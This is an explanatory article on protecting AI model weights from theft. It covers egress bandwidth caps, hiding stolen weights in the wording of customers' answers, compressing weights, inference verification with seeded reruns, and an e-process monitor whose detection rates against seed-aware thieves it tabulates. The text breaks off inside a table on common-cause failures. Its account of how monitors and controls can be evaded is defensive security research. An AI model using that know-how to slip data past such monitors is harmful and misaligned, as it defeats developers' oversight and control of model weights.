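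Even when all code is signed, a compromised host can run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights, even if each one is harmless by itself. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator's built-in software checks that operations run in an approved order, and the host's processor does not have to be trusted. Alternatively, a developer can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the developer's software more complicated. Changes to chips take years, so the draft urges developers to talk to manufacturers while designs can still be changed.

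### Weights in other companies' data centres

A developer can rebuild its own network, but much of the hardware belongs to someone else. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and warns investors that the large cloud providers also compete with it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business on terms that run into 2029. Commitments this large and long make it hard for Anthropic to move all its computing onto its own hardware.

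The people who run those data centres can get close to machines that hold the weights. People have disagreed about whether Anthropic's security policy promises protection against them. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams but excludes sophisticated insiders, those who can get access to the weights. Critics argued that "insiders" meant Anthropic's own employees, so if an executive at a cloud provider sent spies to the machines in the provider's own building, that would be corporate espionage, which Anthropic had promised to withstand. One critic estimated that the excluded group would be 50 to 100 people on the ordinary reading, and 2,000 to 3,000 if it included the providers' staff.

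An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion did cover them. People with authorised access are hard to defend against regardless of who employs them, and Anthropic has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them. The employee added that the main worry with models of that generation was individuals and small terrorist groups, and offered to push for clearer wording. Even the critics thought such a theft unlikely, and others pointed out that a provider caught stealing from a customer would suffer ruinous damage and its executives might go to prison.

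The critics have the stronger argument about the wording, since few readers would take "internal employees" to include a competitor's technicians. Anthropic updated its policy in August 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. Its risk report from the same month still excludes sophisticated insiders, so who belongs to that group still matters.

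The map used to find a minimum cut needs a link for any technician who can reach the machine, whichever company employs them. The developer can try to control that link by contract, as Anthropic does when it requires partners to have security equivalent to its own. Confidential computing would give stronger protection, because the technician couldn't read the machine's contents. But the commercial versions that Thiergart and colleagues examined exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and data centre staff have physical access. A developer that rents machines with that hardware therefore has to include the provider's locks, guards and hiring checks in its cut.

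## How long would theft take through an exit that has to stay open?

The redesigned example network still has two open links that lead away from the weights. The gate sends results to the research network (G–R), and the inference fleet sends answers to the API gateway (I–P). The developer can't close either link without stopping its research or its sales, but it can limit how fast data crosses them. That sets a minimum time for a theft:

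minimum time = (size of the weights after compression) / (outbound rate that the thief can use)

The outbound rate can't exceed the combined capacity of the links in a cut. The first section's data hall could lose two terabytes in 24 minutes because its smallest cut carried 11 gigabits per second. To make that theft take two years, the company would have to slow outbound traffic about 43,000-fold, to 254 kilobits per second (kbit/s).

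A rate limit only counts bits, so it doesn't have to recognise weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. This holds even if the thief controls every machine inside, provided that the limit works and covers every exit.

### The case for upload limits

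Most secrets are too small to protect by limiting uploads, but model weights are not. In the blog post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) asked whether a developer could set a limit low enough that the weights would never get out, while customers still got their answers. That depends on how much data a model outputs over its lifetime compared with the size of its weights.

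A rough calculation shows why this might work. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a common guide for allocating training compute, a developer trains on about 20 tokens for each weight. Suppose the model later writes as many tokens for customers as it read in training, and each weight takes up 16 bits. As plain text, at about 36 bits per token, its output would be 45 times the size of the model. At 1 bit per token it would be 1.25 times the model's size, and at 0.1 bits an eighth. Greenblatt thought the number of tokens written could be lower, or ten or even a hundred times higher.

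Greenblatt's method for shrinking the answers uses a second, weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. One copy runs beside the strong model and another runs outside the limit. Both copies predict each next token of the answer. The inner site sends only the information needed to correct the predictions, and the outer site uses it to rebuild the full text. Tokens that the weak model predicts confidently take almost no data to send. The customer's prompt, rejected drafts and hidden reasoning don't have to leave the inner site.

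In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger compressed output to below 1 bit per token, but he thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. Greenblatt's estimate for GPT-6, which was then still hypothetical, assumed 100 terabytes of weights and 800 trillion tokens of output. That output would take up 10 terabytes at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of the size of the weights, and would be as large as the weights at 1 bit per token.

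Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without strong guarantees. These are one person's guesses, and no security expert had reviewed the post. Greenblatt later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models that reason for longer. The reasoning can stay inside the data centre, which partly offsets this problem.

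### From proposal to hardware

Anthropic put a version of the idea into practice in May 2025 with egress bandwidth controls that it described as preliminary. The controls slow a theft down and make unusual traffic stand out so that security systems can block it. Anthropic expected its limits to eventually be low enough that even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to finish a theft before being detected.

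That was a goal, and later documents don't show that Anthropic has reached it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed these controls first of ten but claimed only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect. They were still on the list in August, according to ai.rud.is, though Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the February report gives the permitted rate, so outsiders can't work out the minimum time a theft would take.

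In the weight enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues propose, hardware enforces the cap on the output rate, so the cap still limits the loss if software fails or nobody notices the attempt. They would base the rate on the model's size and the expected attacker, but they don't specify numbers. They say the approach works only if the models are substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls.

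### A theft hidden in customers' answers

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated how long a theft would take from a public service. Their thief has already broken into the inference servers and can read the weights, but can't carry out a drive. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief hides the data inside ordinary answers and collects it through fake customer accounts. The time in days is

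T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

They calibrated the numbers roughly to GPT-4:

- M is the size of the model, 2.88 × 10¹³ bits (1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes).
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression.
- E is the output per user per day. Ten pages of text come to 240,000 bits.
- N is the number of accounts the thief uses, at most 200,000. That is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users.
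- s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data, at most 0.1.

With the highest values of N and s, the thief gets 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day. At that rate, stealing the full-size model takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the thief can first shrink the weights 32-fold, the theft takes about 188 days.

Compression also improves the thief's chance of escaping notice. If the developer has a probability p of detecting the theft each day, a theft that takes T days goes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1%, assuming that the thief would be careful enough to keep it low. The chance of success is then about 0.25% for the full-size model and 83% for the compressed one. If better monitoring raised p to 1%, the chance for the compressed model would fall to 15%.

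The type of output matters even more than compression. Each row of this table adds something to the average user's daily output:

| Daily output per user | Time for the full-size model | Time if 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

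A single image takes up as much data as 500 pages of text. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that produce images and sound. If only text crosses the boundary around the language model, a developer can sell images and the theft time in the first row still applies. That time would also be shorter if customers used far more text. If the average user received 100 pages a day, theft with compression would take 19 days.

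### How small stolen weights can get

The 32-fold figure has a large effect on these results, and the evidence for it comes from much smaller models. Developers already compress weights two- to fourfold to run models more cheaply, but those models have to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues tested how far this goes on two open models from the Qwen2 family. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%:

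| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | – | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | – | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost less than two points when it was compressed from about 3 gigabytes to 0.2. The repair training alone can't explain this, because a model that started from random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, but it had only a twentieth as much repair training, so these results can't show whether large models are easier or harder to compress.

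A 32-fold reduction leaves half a bit per weight, which is less than any row in the table. Brown and colleagues call this level extreme, but they have one reason to think that frontier models might shrink even further. When they compressed Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights, 160-fold to 0.1 bits per weight, the weights stayed close to the originals. But they didn't fully test the compressed model's abilities, and a model can lose abilities that matter even if its weights are close to the originals on average. The model in the theft calculation is also about 25 times larger than that Llama and 250 times larger than the bigger Qwen2 model.

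So 32 could be too high or too low for a frontier model. If it is too high, the defender's cap is tighter than it needs to be, and if it is too low, the weights get out sooner than the defender planned.

Defenders have had less success at making weights harder to steal piece by piece. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made the compressed copy only 3–10% larger. Greenblatt had suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces copied on different days wouldn't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief would need few resources to make a single rearranged layer useful again, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

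### Setting the cap

Rearranging the same formula gives the cap for a chosen holding time. Suppose the developer wants to hold the 3.6-terabyte model for two years, or about 63 million seconds. It should assume that a thief who controls the machines inside can use the whole outbound line. The cap is then the size of the weights divided by the time: 2.88 × 10¹³ / 63 million ≈ 457,000 bits per second.

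| Assumption about the weights | Data to move | Cap on all exits together | People who could each receive ten pages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 3.6 TB | 457 kbit/s | 164,000 |
| 4 bits per weight | 900 GB | 114 kbit/s | 41,000 |
| 32 times smaller | 113 GB | 14 kbit/s | 5,100 |
| 160 times smaller | 23 GB | 2.9 kbit/s | 1,000 |

Smaller models need lower caps. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more. A 500-gigabyte file would need a cap of 63 kbit/s even if the thief couldn't compress it.

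The last column of the table shows which services could operate under such a cap. At 14 kbit/s, a few thousand employees can read a model's answers as plain text. A public service with 100 million users, each receiving ten pages a day, needs 278 Mbit/s, more than 600 times the loosest cap in the table. A thief with full use of that bandwidth could take the uncompressed model in 29 hours. The worked case's figure of 6,000 days therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the thief can use only 0.02% of the traffic (0.2% of the accounts and a tenth of their output).

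Compressing the answers would slow theft, but not enough. At 1 bit per token, the same service needs 7.7 megabits per second, and a thief who used all of it would have the full-size model in 43 days. At 0.1 bits per token, the theft would take about 14 months, or two weeks if the weights were compressed 32-fold. Greenblatt's GPT-6 estimate assumed a similar amount of text but gave a much longer theft time because its model was 28 times larger.

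Rinberg and colleagues measured how much current methods can compress text. On real chat conversations, the common program gzip reduced text to 77% of its size as tokens. A language model reduced it to 18%, and one adapted to the topic of the conversation reduced it to 9%. Asking the strong model to rewrite competition maths solutions tersely before compressing them reduced them to 3–4%. Without the rewrite, all these methods reproduce the text exactly. Those that use a language model work only if the sender's and receiver's models make identical predictions, so small numerical differences between their computers can make the compressed text unreadable.

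They also tried sending only ten bits per problem. Claude Haiku, a small model, wrote an answer and asked ten yes-or-no questions about it. The stronger Claude Opus replied to each question with one bit, and Haiku revised its answer. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model had solved, Haiku then solved 23–72% on the easier tests and 7–38% on the harder ones, where the 38% was on programming tasks.

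These results overstate how well the method would work in real use, because Opus could see the correct answer when it replied. Much of the improvement also came from Haiku checking its own work. On school maths problems, Haiku fixed 23% of these failures with Opus's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. Ten bits may be enough to point out a mistake, but not to convey a long piece of code that the small model can't write itself.

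Long pieces of code are a problem for the SL5 design too, because models that automate research write much faster than employees read. An agent that produces 100 tokens per second (an assumed rate) needs 3.6 kbit/s as plain text, so a cap of 14 kbit/s has room for only about four of them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing more of the work inside the enclave and sending out less: removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results, or passing a high-level plan to less capable models outside to carry out. This makes it easier to stay under the cap, but the best model then doesn't write most of the code in the wider network.

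### Several exits and physical media

How long theft takes depends on the combined rate of all the exits. If five sites hold the same model and each may send 457 kbit/s, a thief inside all of them can take a different fifth of the weights from each, which cuts the time from two years to 146 days. To keep it at two years, the sites have to share the 457 kbit/s, at about 91 kbit/s each. In the redesigned example network, the links G–R and I–P also have to share the allowance, so giving customers more leaves less for researchers.

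Sharing an allowance is harder when other companies run some of the sites. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weight security to become harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security is at different stages. If one site has no working cap, a thief can copy the whole model out through it as fast as that site's connection allows.

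A thief who carries the weights out on a drive bypasses a network cap. At 32-fold compression, the 3.6-terabyte model would fit on an ordinary 128-gigabyte memory stick, and Brown and colleagues leave thieves with physical access out of their calculation. Greenblatt proposed a building with thick walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch each other. This would be expensive, but forcing thieves to steal the weights in person would still be progress, because far fewer attackers can get a person into a data centre than can attack it over the internet.

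The encrypted drives that carry larger transfers out of an enclave are a physical exit too. If two sites exchanged training updates as large as the weights once a day, the drives would move as much data in one day as the two-year cap allows in 730 days. The cap doesn't protect this route, so encryption and the people who handle the drives have to protect it.

Even on the network, a thief may be able to send information without adding any bits to the count, for example through the timing of messages. Greenblatt expected that a developer could keep such channels negligible, but only if the computers that operate the outgoing cable are secure. The post recommends putting several independent meters on the cable and using one that physically can't carry data much faster than the limit.

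### How much to trust the odds of detection

The minimum time can be calculated from the size of the weights and the rate of transfer. Calculating the odds of detection also requires assuming that the chance is the same every day, regardless of what happened the day before. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a busier thief might be easier to notice, which their formula leaves out. The thief may also have to compress the weights on the developer's machines, which could expose the theft.

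A longer theft may not give the developer as many chances to catch it as the formula implies. Suppose there is an even chance that the monitoring can never detect this kind of theft, and an even chance that it detects it with a probability of 0.2% a day. The average daily probability is still 0.1%, but the thief's chance of finishing the 6,000-day theft is about 50% instead of 0.25%, because extra days don't help if the monitoring can't detect the theft at all. For the 188-day theft, the chance barely changes, from 83% to 84%. A developer should be wary of relying on detection to make a very slow theft nearly impossible.

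An intruder who can't get the weights out can still use them where they are. Greenblatt notes that someone who has taken over the data centre could run the model there without monitoring and take away only the answers. This is less damaging than a stolen copy, since the developer can end it by regaining control of the machines. But the intruder could send out a few pages of answers within minutes under any cap in the table.

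## Can checking a model's outputs narrow that exit further?

A cap low enough to protect the weights would cut off most customers of a public service, so the link that carries their answers (I–P in the example network) needs another defence. Reading the answers won't reliably reveal data a thief has hidden in their wording, because there are usually many natural ways to phrase a reply.

The developer can check a model's outputs because it can work out what the model should have written. In inference verification, a second, trusted server reruns some of the requests and compares the results with what customers received. If this check catches all but very small differences, an attacker can hide little data in each answer.

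### Rerunning a request

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. This randomness would normally give a thief an excuse for any plausible choice of words. But computers generate the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a server that has the model, the prompt and the seed can calculate which token should come next. The check works like this:

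1. The API gateway logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the software version.
2. The verification server picks answers from the log at random.
3. It runs its own copy of the model on each one and measures how likely an honest server was to choose each token.
4. If unlikely tokens are too common, the security team investigates the machines that produced them. A stricter developer could hold back each answer until it passes.

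Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the verification server already has the whole text and can score all the tokens in one pass. The server also needs to check only a small sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, whether the service sends a million answers a day or a billion.

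### Why an honest rerun can differ

Even with the same seed, two honest runs don't always produce the same text, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each sum is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on its hardware and software. It also depends on the batch size, the number of requests the processor handles together (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*), and batch size changes with customer demand.

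These tiny errors can change which token has the highest total when two are almost tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, reran honest answers from four open models and got a different token at 0.4% to 1.75% of positions. A verifier that rejected every answer with at least one mismatched token would have rejected between 41% and 87% of these honest answers.

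A verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and a compromised server can use them to hide data. If the verifier would accept any of k tokens at some position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ k bits. That is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two, and about 17 bits for an unchecked choice from a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The sum over a whole answer limits how much data it can hide, whatever method the thief uses.

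### How much can get through

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues build on a scheme that Rinberg and others published in November 2025. The scheme models the theft as a game in which the thief receives a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and has to pass it to an accomplice through the model's output. A checker that has the seed sees the output first. The thief loses if the checker flags the output or if the accomplice can't reconstruct the whole string.

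Suppose the output has ℓ tokens and the checker leaves at most r bits of choice per token on average. Then at most 2^(ℓr) different outputs can pass, while there are 2^n possible strings. The thief's chance of winning is at most

2^(ℓr) / 2^n.

This is negligible until ℓr gets close to n, so the thief needs about n/r tokens. Halving r doubles the length of the theft.

The 2025 tests used four open models with up to 30 billion weights and 500 prompts from real chat conversations. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. That would slow a theft more than 200 times, so one that would otherwise take two days would take over a year. The checker wrongly classed fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*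 that 0.5% is about 0.1 bits per token, since an unchecked token can carry up to 17 bits.

At that rate, a thief who controlled every answer of the service with 100 million users would need about 14 months to steal the full-size model, the same as with answers compressed to that size in the previous section. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) found that the slowdown falls to between 60 and 118 times when the thief also controls the prompts. At worst, this would cut the 14 months to about five.

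A thief can hide more data in the output of a busier data centre. Cankaya and colleagues consider 200,000 processors that each generate 2,000 tokens per second. At 0.1 bits per token, their output could carry 40 megabits per second of hidden data. That is enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days, compared with about 20 minutes without verification. This is a worst case, in which every processor runs at full speed and the thief controls all the output.

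The limit also depends on several conditions:

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The log matches what customers received | Altered answers never reach the verifier |
| The thief can't predict which answers the verifier will check | The thief can avoid the sample |
| The thief can't choose the seeds | Answers can carry data and still look honest |
| Every outgoing message answers a logged request | Extra messages can carry data |
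| Data can't leave through side channels, such as the timing of messages | The thief doesn't need to alter any words |
| The verifier is honest | Every answer can pass |

Because of the first condition, the log belongs at the API gateway and not on the inference fleet, which the thief may control. To limit the side channels, Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that sends data on a fixed schedule, but they have not yet tested it in hardware. They also considered a thief who signals by faking hardware failures. At the normal failure rate for 200,000 processors, about 96 a day, this would leak only about one kilobit a day. The wording of the answers would still be by far the largest channel.

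### Adding up weak evidence

Even with a limit on hidden data, a developer still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. If the verifier wrongly classes 1 honest token in 10,000 as dangerous, an alarm that responds to any such token will go off about once every 15 pages. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used the 2025 scheme this way, the alarm went off in over 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seeds. The comparison is a little harsh because the 2025 scheme left open how to combine the scores of many tokens, but someone has to decide that before a developer can use it.

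Combining many tokens makes the evidence stronger. *DiFR* (2025), a parallel paper on the same kind of check, reports that batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens are enough to reliably detect a wrongly configured server. Checking a batch of that size shows whether something is wrong with the batch, but not which answer caused the problem.

A developer would also like to look at the evidence after every answer and respond as soon as it is strong enough. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 250 independent tests have a 92% chance of at least one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead use an e-process, a running score that starts at 1 and has no tendency to grow as long as the server is honest. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by

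1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a certain kind of mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The monitor sets λ, which controls how strongly it reacts, before checking the answer.

If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and one without halves it. If one honest answer in ten has a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever having 200 times the starting amount. An alarm at 200 therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of ever going off by mistake, even if the developer checks the score after every answer for years. If the server starts to misbehave, the score can rise quickly. Four answers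 in a row with mismatches would take it from 1 to 915.

The actual monitor averages seven scores, which count mismatches at different distances from a tie. A mismatch far from a tie is harder to explain by rounding. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, including the risk that the estimates of q are too low. No false alarms occurred in the tests on honest answers.

The monitor caught every attack by a thief who didn't know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seeds can keep the mismatches close to ties, at the price of sending less data. The table shows how often the monitor caught this thief within 250 answers, at three rates of hidden data for each model:

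| Model | Lowest rate (bits per token) | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069: 0% | 0.0182: 46% | 0.0357: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103: 6% | 0.0258: 100% | 0.0474: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096: 0% | 0.0238: 0% | 0.0464: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068: 0% | 0.0165: 0% | 0.0304: 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their outputs contained more mismatches even when no one was stealing weights, which made theft harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that this design caused the difference, but the result is worrying because most frontier models use it.

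A real theft would take far more than 250 answers, so the monitor would have much longer to catch it. The extra time helps only if the thief causes more mismatches than q allows for. Below that level, the score does not tend to rise, and the monitor could run for years without raising an alarm. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief who controlled all the answers of the 100-million-user service would need almost four years to steal the full-size model, but only about 45 days if the weights were 32 times smaller.

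The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the server was honest while the developer estimated q, and that customers keep sending similar prompts. The developer has to estimate q again after a new software version or a change in how people use the model. The tested attacks relied on the probabilities behind each token, so developers can block those attacks by withholding the probabilities, as Anthropic's interface does. A thief could still send data without them, but more slowly.

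### Making reruns exact

The remaining channel would close if honest reruns always matched, and Cankaya found that they usually can. Unmodified programs gave results identical to the last bit when the type of processor, software, arrangement of processors and batch size were the same, even on processors rented from different companies. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Most of these conditions rarely change, so the developer's main extra work is logging the batch size, one whole number for each step.

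The verification server doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and imitates how several Nvidia processors round numbers. In one test on a small model, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values with no differences.

If reruns are exact, a single mismatch shows that something is wrong. A random sample of 3,200 answers then has a 96% chance of exposing a server that alters 0.1% of its answers. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of CPUs could do the checking, even with the slow imitation program.

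The program doesn't yet imitate mixture-of-experts models, although most of those that Cankaya tested gave identical results when rerun on the same hardware. A compromised server might also regain a little freedom by choosing or misreporting its batch sizes. Software whose results don't depend on batch size would prevent this. An early version made models about 20% slower, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal slowdown with its V4 models.

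### What this does to the cap

Theft of model weights can be fast, intermediate or slow. A fast theft is over before anyone can react, as when 10,000 compromised servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives people time to stop it. A slow theft takes perhaps two years, long enough that better models have replaced the stolen one by the end. A cap on outbound data can turn a fast theft into an intermediate one. Verification can then help the developer either catch the thief or turn the theft into a slow one.

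If a thief can use only 0.5% of the outbound bits, the developer can send 200 times as much data without making the theft any faster. The previous section's cap of 14 kbit/s, at which stealing weights compressed 32-fold would take two years, becomes about 2.9 Mbit/s. If the developer sends each token as a 17-bit number, it can send about two million people ten pages a day at that rate. The service with 100 million users would still need a rate over 40 times higher.

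Raising the cap makes the two-year estimate for stealing the weights depend on the verifier. If the verifier fails, a thief with full use of 2.9 Mbit/s could take the compressed weights in less than four days. Under the original cap, the theft would still have taken two years.

Compressing the answers restores some of this protection, because the developer can serve the same customers under a lower cap. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post about the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, gives a rough example in which a company sends out one terabyte of text a day and its model is also one terabyte. A cap that just fits this traffic protects the weights for one day.

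| Method | Minimum time for the theft |
|---|---|
| No compression | 1 day |
| Compression with a language model | 5 days |
| The same, adapted to the topic | 10 days |
| Terse rewriting first (maths and code) | 20 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 250 days |

The last row assumes that the method always works, which it doesn't. The starting figures are also uncertain. A reader of the post estimated that one data centre's daily text and the model are each 1 to 10 terabytes, so every row could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

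The gains from compression and verification don't multiply. Topic-adapted compression shrinks text to 9% of its size, or about 1.5 bits per token, but it doesn't change how many wordings the verifier would accept. Hidden data can still take up 0.1 bits per token, so compression doesn't slow a thief who has to get past the verifier. If the verifier fails, however, compression lowers the cap for the same customers from 2.9 Mbit/s to about 257 kbit/s, and stealing the compressed weights takes about 40 days instead of less than four.

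Rinberg and colleagues also suggest giving more capable models stricter caps. The most capable model would send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which would write the replies to customers. This makes sense if a model's danger grows steadily with its abilities. If every model above a certain level of ability is too dangerous to lose to thieves, the weaker model may need an equally strict cap.

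### Keys, honest answers and the verifier itself

Verification protects large files much better than small ones. At 0.1 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 2,600 tokens, or four pages of text. The redesigned example network relied on encrypted backups, so a thief who had already copied one would need only those four pages to decrypt it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that limiting a thief to the low rates their monitor missed could slow the theft of weights but would not stop the theft of small secrets. The developer therefore has to keep such keys off the inference fleet, for example in the hardware security modules described earlier.

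Adapters, small add-on files that specialise a model for a task, are larger than a key but smaller than a full set of weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers an organisation that runs a public model with a private 100-megabyte adapter and sends out a gigabyte of text a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic could take the adapter in 2.4 hours. If verification left only 0.5% of the traffic usable, the theft would take 20 days.

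Distillation passes the check because it uses the model's genuine answers. Verification also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive or copying them over a link from the inference fleet to an engineer's laptop. The tests covered only text, so a service that also sends images or speech from the same servers would need another way to check those outputs.

The verification server adds a starting point to the map because it needs its own copy of the weights, but it has very little to send out. If it gives a one-bit answer, pass or fail, and checks 10,000 answers a day, a thief would need about 250,000 years to send out the weights through its verdicts, even if they were compressed 32-fold. Its software can also be simpler than the inference fleet's because it doesn't have to minimize customers' waiting time. But a thief who controls both servers can make every answer pass,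 so the verification server needs different administrators and, as far as possible, different software from the fleet it checks.

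## How much protection is left when controls can fail together?

Any two controls can share a weakness, as an inference fleet and a verification server do when they have the same administrators. The shortest routes in the original example network have two links, so there is room for two layers of controls: five near the weights (T–R, C–R, I–R, C–B and I–P) and four further out (R–L, R–E, B–outside and P–outside). The second layer takes 26 staff-months, and how much protection it adds depends on how often a control in that layer fails at the same time as the one in front of it.

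Suppose each of the nine controls has a 1% chance of failing during an attempted theft, and the thief finds any open route. The 1% is invented, and a real developer may have little evidence for its own figure.

### One layer, then two

With only the first layer in place, a single failure is enough for a theft, because every route crosses exactly one of the five links. Boole's inequality gives an upper limit on the risk: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their chances. It is also no smaller than the largest of them. If the controls fail with probabilities p₁ to p₅, then

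largest of p₁, …, p₅ ≤ P(breach) ≤ p₁ + … + p₅.

The breach probability therefore lies between 1% and 5%. It is 5% if no two controls ever fail at the same time, since each failure then gives the thief a separate opportunity. It is 1% if all five always fail together, since the thief then gets an opportunity only as often as a single control fails. Shared failures within a layer thus help the defender. If the five controls fail independently, the probability is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

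With both layers in place, the thief needs a failure in each. Fréchet's bounds apply here: the chance that two events both happen is at most the smaller of their two chances, and at least their sum minus one (or zero, if that is negative). Let F₁ be the event that some control in the first layer fails, and F₂ the same for the second layer. Then

P(breach) ≤ P(F₁ and F₂) ≤ the smaller of P(F₁) and P(F₂).

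By Boole's inequality, P(F₁) is at most 5% and P(F₂) is at most 4%. A breach requires both layers to fail, so its probability is at most 4%. It could be zero, because the layers might never fail at the same time.

Independence gives a far lower figure than 4%. Each of the eight routes crosses one control in each layer, so each is open with probability 1% × 1% = 0.01%. Adding up the eight routes gives 0.08%. (The exact figure is 0.079%, because several routes can be open at once.)

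The network can reach the 4% limit if its controls fail in pairs. Suppose T–R always fails with R–L, C–R with R–E, C–B with B–outside, and I–P with P–outside, and no two of these pairs fail at the same time. Each pair opens a route 1% of the time, so some route is open 4% of the time, about fifty times as often as if the controls failed independently. A developer who knows nothing about how its controls fail together can claim only that the second layer lowers the worst case from 5% to 4%.

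### The beta-factor model

Real controls probably fall somewhere between full independence and the worst case. Nuclear engineers have worked on the problem of parts failing together for half a century. A reactor has spare pumps and valves so that it stays safe if one fails, but a common cause, such as a fire or a maintenance error, can disable all the spares together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such failures to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That same year, K. N. Fleming proposed the beta-factor model for redundant safety systems.

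The model has one extra number, β, the share of each component's failures that come from the common cause. The rest are independent. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, the model assumes that the common cause disables every component in the group whenever it occurs.

If β is 10% in the example network, each control's 1% splits into a 0.1% chance that a common cause opens all nine links and a 0.9% chance that the control fails by itself. With p for the 1%, the breach probability is roughly

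βp + 8(1 − β)²p² = 0.1% + 0.065% ≈ 0.16%.

That is twice the figure for independent failures. The table shows both effects of shared failure:

| Share of failures from the common cause (β) | Breach probability, first layer only | Breach probability, both layers | Reduction from adding the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
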